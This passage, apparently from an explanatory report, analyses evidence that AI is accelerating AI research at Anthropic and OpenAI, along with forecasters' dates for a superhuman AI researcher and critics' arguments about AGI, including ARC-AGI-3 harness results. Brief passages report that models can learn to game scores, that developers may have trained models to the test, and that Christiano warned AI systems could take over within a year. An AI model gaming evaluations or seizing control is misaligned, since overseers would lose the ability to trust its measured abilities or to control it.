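Each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the range those points cover. Still, the check supports Naam's estimate of roughly a quarter of an hour. It also shows that his argument about growth depends heavily on choosing 80%. At 50%, the horizon on real work doubled in about five months, compared with METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months on test tasks. The gap between the two is also widening at 50%, but only by about half in seven months.

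The two rows differ because the October curve is flat. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%, so many failures must have causes other than length. An agent that can't handle the code for running models will fail at both short and long tasks involving that code. Such failures hardly affect the 50% horizon but greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If one request in five were impossible regardless of length, no agent could exceed an 80% success rate at any length.

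For the same reason, correcting for bad requests matters more than Naam suggests. If 10% of the October requests were impossible, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the rest. If 20% were impossible, it gives 44 minutes, and the gap from the benchmark prediction shrinks from 33-fold to about 12-fold.

A gap of about that size should appear even if the agents do equally well on both kinds of task, as long as OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take. METR's task lengths come from people new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers when METR compared them. At 50% success, METR's estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, at the top of that range.

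Some forecasters had also allowed for a large gap between tests and real work. Lifland's 2025 target, a test horizon of 10 years, was 20 times the six months of real work that he thought necessary. Naam's figures would raise that factor to between 33 and 41, which adds about one doubling to the required test horizon. Such an allowance works only while the gap stays roughly constant. If agents keep improving more slowly on real work than on tests, every date calculated from the test trend will be too early, and the error will grow each year.

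### How both records could be right

Agents that fail often can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, and the agents succeed at 46% of them. That saves about 14 hours of work. If checking each result takes half an hour, or five hours in total, the net saving is nearly nine hours. The gain disappears if the failures are hard to spot or if checking takes as long as doing the work. A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore possible with agents no more reliable than OpenAI's, and those agents could still be far from replacing the people who check them.

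The two companies' rates of progress are harder to reconcile. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but OpenAI's rate is far from double Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents, so if AI help by itself doubled the pace of progress, some of the increase should appear in OpenAI's rate.

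Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leaders, which would also fit the lower figure of 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers' models. OpenAI may also have lost some progress to its safety measures, since it shut down part of its training system on 20 July and then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Or AI may have begun to help Anthropic earlier, or helped it more, than it helped OpenAI.

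Better records could separate these possibilities. If OpenAI gave each new model the same set of past research requests, the results would show how much the agents had improved, regardless of what its researchers now delegate. People could time some of those tasks and check the classifier's verdicts. Anthropic could publish success rates by task length, so outsiders could see whether its agents are more reliable than OpenAI's. All three companies could report how fast their research compute and staff are growing, along with index scores that include unreleased models. If progress at OpenAI and Google also sped up while those inputs grew at their old rate, AI would be the most likely cause. If only Anthropic's progress sped up, or if research compute rose along with progress at all three companies, METR's 80% would be too high.

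## How forecasters turned the company figures into dates

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used it to move their forecasts earlier. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, that milestone had an even chance of arriving before 2029 under Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, and he too now thought 2027 likely. The group published in a hurry because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

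### From a doubled pace to a factor of 1.7

The forecasts start from METR's estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and that AI causes perhaps 80% of that acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra progress would give 1.8. If the causes of the speedup multiply each other, as inputs to research do in most of these forecasting models, AI's share becomes an exponent, and 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

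The next table applies the second formula to other estimates of Anthropic's pace and of AI's share.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | AI's share | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central figures | 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| High end of METR's range | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
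| Tadepalli's division of the credit between AI and research compute | 2 | 44% | 1.4 |

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Earlier forecasts assumed that half of progress comes from better software and half from more training compute, and that software progress rises with research labor to the power of 0.55. Under these assumptions, employees who are 1.7 times as productive improve software only 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress is less than 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software must improve 2.4 times as fast. That requires employees to be nearly five times as productive if they get no extra chips for experiments, or 2.4 times as productive if research compute grows in step with labor.

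Anthropic has converted productivity into progress very differently. Its staff had reported being about four times as productive with AI, and the company estimated that AI would have to help roughly ten times as much before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, disputes this estimate, arguing that progress would far more than double if all researchers worked 40 times as fast. The two assumptions above support that objection, since under them a 40-fold gain in productivity makes overall progress about 4.3 times as fast. A fourfold gain makes it 1.6 times as fast, close to what METR's figures imply for October. A forecaster who had believed both the staff's reports and these two assumptions would have had little reason to be surprised in November.

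### Six methods and their dates

Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | A straight line at the recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Exponential growth in the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
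| Anthropic's automation levels | The rising share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | A steady increase in how much each point on the capability index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Self-accelerating software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulations in which AI's speedup is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

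The labor-uplift method gives the latest date. For the August forecast, Lifland and colleagues had extrapolated the growth of uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, the help doubles from 0.5 to 1. The November version relies on what employees say about themselves, which may be too optimistic. But it also leaves out any further acceleration from automated research, and the group sees reasons to think that growth will be faster than exponential.

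For the automation levels, a straight line through Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads (under 1% in February, 26% in August) reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which rises fastest in the middle, passes 99% by about June 2027, and the group's date falls between the two. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extended the same data and got a similar result, forecasting that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly all of it would be automated by the end of that year. Both forecasts depend on the last tasks being about as easy to hand over as the trend suggests, but companies have probably automated the easiest ones first.

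The fourth method starts from the observation that AI helps research more with each point it gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the added help per point has been growing. The date depends on when that growth began. If employees' reports are accurate, AI was already helping a year ago, and extending the trend gives December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help then, the whole speedup has happened within 12 months, so the trend is steeper and the date is July.

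Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. Forecasters can use this result to estimate how fast such an acceleration might be, but not to decide whether one will happen.

The filtered model is the most elaborate of the six. Lifland and colleagues kept only the AI Futures Model's simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. They then required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 as well, which moved the dates later because many of the first group of simulations had a smaller speedup in May and were therefore accelerating faster. The forecast is sensitive to the May figure, which has less evidence behind it than the October one. AI's contribution (the speedup minus 1) grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, so it doubled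 about every three months. If the May speedup had been 1.4, the doubling time would be over seven months.

### The research taste calculation step by step

Extrapolating research taste is the simplest of these methods and shows best which assumptions produce a 2027 date. The group measures taste in standard deviations (SD) of the differences among human researchers. One SD is a typical distance from the average, and about two-thirds of people are within one SD of it. In the AI Futures Model, AI's research taste improves by 3 SD for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin (2026) later varied this assumption in *AI Takeoff* to test the forecast.

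If AI progress is now twice as fast as in 2025, taste improves by about 6 SD a year. If AI was 5.5 SD short of what a superhuman AI researcher needs in September 2026, it would close the gap in 11 months, by August 2027. The 5.5 SD figure is inferred from the group's answer, which was a date between July and September. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Time to close the gap | Date |
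|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | August 2027 |
| Progress is 3 times as fast as in 2025 | 7 months | April 2027 |
| Progress is 1.3 times as fast as in 2025 | 17 months | February 2028 |
| AI already has the taste of a median researcher, a gap of about 3 SD | 6 months | March 2027 |
| Taste improves by 1.5 SD per year of 2025-pace progress | 22 months | July 2028 |
| Taste improves by 0.5 SD per year of 2025-pace progress | 66 months | March 2032 |

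The gap in the fourth row assumes the target is the best of about a thousand researchers, who would be roughly 3 SD above the median. That row also helps explain why the filtered model gives a date as early as February, because in its median simulation AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September.

Going from the low end to the high end of METR's range for Anthropic's pace moves the date by only ten months. The date depends far more on how fast taste improves, which METR's public report doesn't measure. Anthropic's acceleration is on well-specified tasks, so the forecast also depends on taste improving along with them. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that progress won't speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

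The group combined these results with judgement to reach its overall forecast. It considered a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

### Why the group's own model was surprised

Less than three months earlier, the group's model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in use.

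Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates is the way the model treats coding by AI that is nearly an automated coder. The explanation matters for the dates because a speedup of 1.7 shows that AI is closer to doing the research alone if AI is more capable than expected, but not if AI is just more useful to researchers at a given level of ability than in the model.

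Keeping only the simulations that match the present can't settle this. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs would reach a speedup of 1.7 in time, and those would have unusual inputs. If the model's structure is wrong, they match the present for the wrong reasons and may be a poor guide to 2027.

The group also says that the current speedup in research from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But in the group's broader comparison, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%, which by the same arithmetic puts the rise between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both findings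 could be right, because the five-month lead applies only to AI's help with research, and other measures could be behind.

### How other forecasters reacted

Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He was cautious because past observations are noisy, and when growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration moves the date a great deal. He worried that some people had started treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility.

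He was also puzzled that METR's assessment had changed so many minds. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves, and Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for labor and compute appears above, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. His range is close to the lower estimates in the first table, so he was nearly right if Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.4 or if AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

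Paul Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. That could soon lead to billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything. According to Mowshowitz's summary of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

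The comparison with mathematics supports part of this forecast, because it shows that AI can go quickly from assisting experts to doing difficult intellectual work. But a computer can often check a proof, whereas testing a research direction may take months and many chips.

Patel also moved towards shorter timelines. According to ronbodkin, he argues that AI research provides its own feedback. Researchers test ideas on small models and then run the best ones at full scale, which shows whether the small-scale results carried over. Developers could use those results to train AI to better predict which ideas will work at full scale, so this part of research taste may be easier to teach than it seems.

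Some AI company employees, speaking for themselves, doubted the evidence. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI reports objections from his colleague David Holtz and from Google DeepMind's Séb Krier. They objected that Anthropic's redactions left the public report without enough empirical rigour, and that the company's progress seemed to come from spending on compute, which was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more of itself, from a stronger kind. He argues that the debate has lumped the two together, and that the field has long used AI to improve AI. A company can therefore become much faster through weak recursion while people still control the research. The AI Futures Project's dates require more, because its milestone is AI that can do the research without people.

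### How much one assessment can show

A forecaster who trusted the August model should not simply have replaced its answer with METR's. Suppose that before the assessment a speedup of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance of being real. Suppose also that METR would report figures like these 60% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if the true speedup were smaller (all but the 4% are invented). The chance that it is real then rises to 14%:

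0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 0.14

If the starting chance is 20% instead, the same evidence raises it to 50%. The November forecast therefore makes sense only to someone who also thinks that the August model was badly wrong, or that METR's estimate is much more reliable than it is in this example. There is a case for the first view because the model's makers had already corrected several mistakes in its predecessors. There is also a case for the second because METR had seen evidence that it could not publish, though readers can't check that evidence.

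The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it appears because some of them share sources. The taste extrapolation, the filtered model and the fourth method's July date all depend on METR's estimates for Anthropic. The fourth method's December date and the labor-uplift method both use employees' reports. The automation levels are Anthropic's own ratings. If the estimates of Anthropic's pace are too high, several of the dates move later together.

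Relying on one company is less of a problem for this milestone than for a forecast about the whole industry, because only one company needs to have a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast depends more on whether Anthropic's faster pace will last, which it won't if the company was only catching up with its rivals. If part of the rise was a one-off jump from the larger Mythos models, the lasting pace is 1.63 times the earlier one, according to dprkay's fit. Using that pace in the taste calculation moves the date only from August to about October or November 2027, as long as the other assumptions hold.

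### From faster coding to better judgement

The weakest of those assumptions is that research taste will keep improving at 3 SD per year of 2025-pace progress. The model by ronbodkin, built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, splits taste into two skills. "Transfer", the skill Patel has in mind, is picking small experiments whose gains carry over to large training runs. "Validity" is knowing whether a better score means a better model in real use. Scores can mislead, and models can learn to game them. Checking them takes real-world tests, so developers have little to train this skill on.

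When both skills improve by 3 SD per year of 2025-pace progress, this model predicts top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. When validity improves by only 0.5 SD, it predicts February 2029. Slowing one skill's improvement sixfold delays the milestone by only 20 months because the other gains compound. Both rates are judgements, but the comparison shows that a forecaster can accept METR's findings in full and still expect the milestone well after 2027.

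Evidence from programming also suggests that different skills are improving at different rates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's usual tests. Its author had expected a factor of four. On tasks chosen at random from AI companies' work, the estimated horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. Together, these estimates imply that AI can do projects 40 to 60 times longer on the easy-to-check tasks than on typical company work. The author did not think the gap between METR's tests and company work was growing quickly, but Naam, using later data from OpenAI, thinks it is.

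These results help explain how AI could speed up Anthropic's research so much before it can choose good research directions. They also give a reason to expect the speedup to level off once AI has taken over most of the checkable work, unless its judgement improves too. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, argues that outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, a company could automate much of its own research in 2027 and still have to wait for that data before its AI could match experts in other fields.

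## The argument that new methods are needed

Some researchers think AGI requires a method that no one has discovered yet, and that more data and chips won't replace it. They argue that language models can't do certain things any general intelligence must do, such as learning on the job or coping with a problem unlike anything in their training. People often conflate three claims: that present methods can't reach AGI at any scale, that they won't reach it soon, and that the missing discovery will take a long time. A forecaster can accept one and reject the others. The best-known critics have said fairly clearly what they expect AI to fail at, so it is possible to check how their predictions have turned out.

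### World models, rules and experience

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave the fullest version of his argument in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He holds that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner that searches those predictions for a good sequence of actions. Language models learn to predict words, and people seldom write down the basic things toddlers know about objects. LeCun would instead train a machine on video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next rather than every pixel. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, at the end of 2025 to build such systems at his own company.

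On this view, language models should fail at everyday physics and long plans. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, OpenAI's models correctly answered that it does. He also argued that errors must accumulate in long answers. If each word has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 5,000-word answer has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, chance of staying correct. The weak point is the assumption that models can't recover, since later models learned to notice and fix many of their own mistakes, and some now finish tasks that take a person a working week. His argument has held up better for robots, which have to predict a continuous and cluttered physical world.

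Gary Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples but become unreliable further away, because they don't learn rules that apply to any input, as x + x = 2x applies to any number. He proposes a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system, which combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. Without such a system, he expects models to keep making unpredictable mistakes on unfamiliar, open-ended work.

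Marcus has turned this into a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on AI's progress on ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of them. Three days later, he thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

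Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn from the wrong source. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model trained to imitate text learns to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen. He argued that because the model has no goal in the world, nothing that happens can count as evidence that it was wrong. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake models that depend on human writing.

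Developers have since moved partway towards Sutton's position by training language models on the results of the models' own attempts at checkable tasks. The success of this training supports his view that experience is valuable, but it counts against his view that language models are a bad place to start, because the gains came from adding experience to a model that had first learned from text. This learning still mostly ends when the company releases the model, and Sutton wants it to continue for as long as the system is running.

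### Puzzles that nobody can study for

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, objects to the way people measure AI. A company can make a model skilled at almost any task by giving it enough examples, so high skill is weak evidence of how the model would handle a task that nobody prepared it for. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he complains that the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the difference between skill and the ability to handle new tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this standard, a person who learns a game in ten minutes is more intelligent than a program that needed a million practice games, even if the program wins.

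Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles with that paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to slide each object until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas about objects and shapes. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

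If Chollet was right, making models bigger would hardly raise their scores, and for years it hardly did. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, used on its own, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

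ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released a harder version in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals. The foundation had over 400 untrained people try the puzzles to make sure all of them were solvable. At launch, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, according to eWeek. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's public competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%.

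The last column of the table comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Released | Earlier AI scores | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 0% to 1.3% for three models at launch; 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.1% to 0.5% at launch; 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

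The first version lasted over five years before a model passed 80%. The second lasted about eleven months and the third about six.

### Games without instructions

Version 3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation set up its own game studio to produce 135 games, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished it on their first encounter.

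The score depends on how many moves a player needs, because Chollet's definition of intelligence is about efficiency. For each level,

level score = (moves by a typical person / moves by the AI)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes only the first three, at twice the human number of moves, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%.

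This formula makes low scores look worse than a simple count of finished levels would. It could also make progress look sudden if models had already been solving the games, but inefficiently. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even in games it could finish. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so most of the rise in scores came from models understanding games they previously could not solve.

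The human standard has also become easier to reach. At launch the foundation based it on the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but it later switched to roughly the median player among those who finished a level.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation published two scores for it on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

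In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning between moves and to compress the older parts when the record gets too long.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much Astra's score depends on this memory. In the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% across OpenAI's settings for how much the model reasons. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". The best run also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

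OpenAI had been asking for such a change since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing old material tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that only a common setup lets people compare models fairly. The 62.7% is the better figure for ranking Astra against models that ran in the same harness, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get, because a customer who wants useful work from a model would not discard its reasoning after every step. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result. Its main list omits the harness used for each score, but it gives GPT-6 as 99.95%, which matches the adapter result. The other scores near 100% probably used adapters too, in which case their differences from the launch scores are not due to the models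 alone.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation called this a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite goal, unlike much of the real world. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

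When version 3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

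The way Astra played also bears on LeCun's and Marcus's arguments. It took dense notes in its own shorthand, a little like algebra, recording where things were, what each control did and the order in which to make moves. It built a model of a small world and planned with it, which refutes a broad claim that language models can't do either. LeCun can still reply that a grid of 4,096 cells that changes only when the player moves is far simpler than a kitchen.

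Marcus called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. The symbols do seem to have helped, as he says. But he had wanted engineers to design hybrid systems, and as far as outsiders can tell, Astra came to use symbols through training. OpenAI has not explained how the model works, which Marcus also complained about. He thinks the main question is how robust the ability is, and he suspects that Astra will do best where a computer can check the answer.

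### Learning the games or learning the test

A model could also score well because its developer prepared it for this kind of puzzle. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, on purpose or by accident. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is no longer new to the model. As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI files use these numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

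The foundation's own results support this suspicion. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same, with 96.5% and 83.9%. But on version 3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling scored 2.6%. The harness may explain part of this gap, but it is unlikely to explain a nearly 30-fold difference. So a high score on the older puzzles shows little about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, even though Chollet designed them to measure that ability.

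For version 3, the foundation tried to prevent this by publishing only 25 games and making the hidden ones different. Early tests suggested this would work against software written for particular games. A harness researchers had built using some of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

Training is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format was public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first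 move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules unusually. Ning thinks these results fit training on games of the same genre.

No outsider has checked Astra's much larger gain as closely. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points at launch on its general index, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had become far better at learning in general, one might expect it to score higher than Sol there too. This is weak evidence, though, because the index mostly tests knowledge, coding and reading, where a model seldom has to learn anything new during the test. A better check would be to run Astra on games like Ning's that its developer has never seen.

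Critics also mention cost. If the adapter total of about $19,000 covers one attempt at each of the 55 hidden games, Astra cost about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Similar cost gaps have closed quickly before. o3 needed an enormous amount of computing to score 87.5% on the easier of the two older versions. By July 2026, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 was scoring over 90% on both at a negligible cost per puzzle.

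### Learning on the job

The games take people about 20 minutes at most, but a job takes months. Patel argued in June 2025 that the main thing language models lack is continual learning. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which could never be good enough to produce a good saxophonist. A new employee, by contrast, may be of little use at first but becomes valuable after six months by learning how the company works.

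He therefore predicted that models would be impressive on tests and disappointing at work. In a thread that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel argued that large companies were failing to transform themselves with AI because "it's genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", not because their managers were too stodgy.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments, which teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this spending would be wasted if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do, because such a system could learn Excel on the job. He expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years, according to a summary of the essay's audio version, *What are we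 scaling?* (2025).

The companies' spending is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that expects a general learner in three years still needs revenue until then, and models that can use Excel provide some. The company might also hope that models trained on narrow programming tasks will help its researchers find the general learner sooner.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar list of gaps when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He thought AGI was about a decade away because agents could not remember what people told them, struggled to use computers and were of little help with code unlike anything already on the internet. His complaint about coding became outdated fastest. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming himself in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. This change does not show progress on memory,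 which mattered more to his forecast.

Others in the industry expected memory to be easier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts these views with those of Patel and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who both considered the problem serious.

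Developers have two main ways to address this problem. They can keep changing a model's weights as it works, which is closer to how people learn but risks damaging what the model already knows. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research has brought this closer than most people assume, and that AGI may therefore arrive sooner. Developers can instead leave the weights alone and give the model a better record of what it has done. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping Astra's earlier reasoning was enough to raise the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

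It is unclear whether this would work over months. Compressing the record discards detail, and a model can't always predict which details will matter later. Patel's saxophone student fails because some skills can't be written down. But much of what an office worker learns in six months is facts and preferences, which can be, so a good written record might be enough for many jobs. Patel had moved towards shorter timelines by November 2026.

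### How long a missing discovery would take

Critics who said that present methods can't reach AGI were right about the methods of 2023. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, years after they had mastered most school exams. Chollet (2025) could fairly say in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". But the plateau was weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, because reasoning training had already made up much of the difference. ARC Prize (2025) put reasoning systems on a par with the invention of language models and wrote in the same post that AGI still needs new ideas. Methods change every year or two, so critics can be right each time they say that present methods are not enough, even as AI gets steadily closer to AGI.

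Test results can't establish what present methods could do at any scale, because a failure shows only that today's models fall short, and a success removes just one reason for thinking that AGI is out of reach for these methods. Expert opinion is also a limited guide. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubted that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI, but that doesn't imply anything about how soon another approach might work.

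The claim that current methods won't reach AGI soon has better support. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. In other fields, developers first have to gather the knowledge and build the checks, which is slow and expensive. This fits METR's finding that models with a time horizon of a working week still did poorly at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments. Gathering this knowledge and building these checks would delay AI that matches experts at everything more than it would delay automated AI research, where developers can check at least part of the work.

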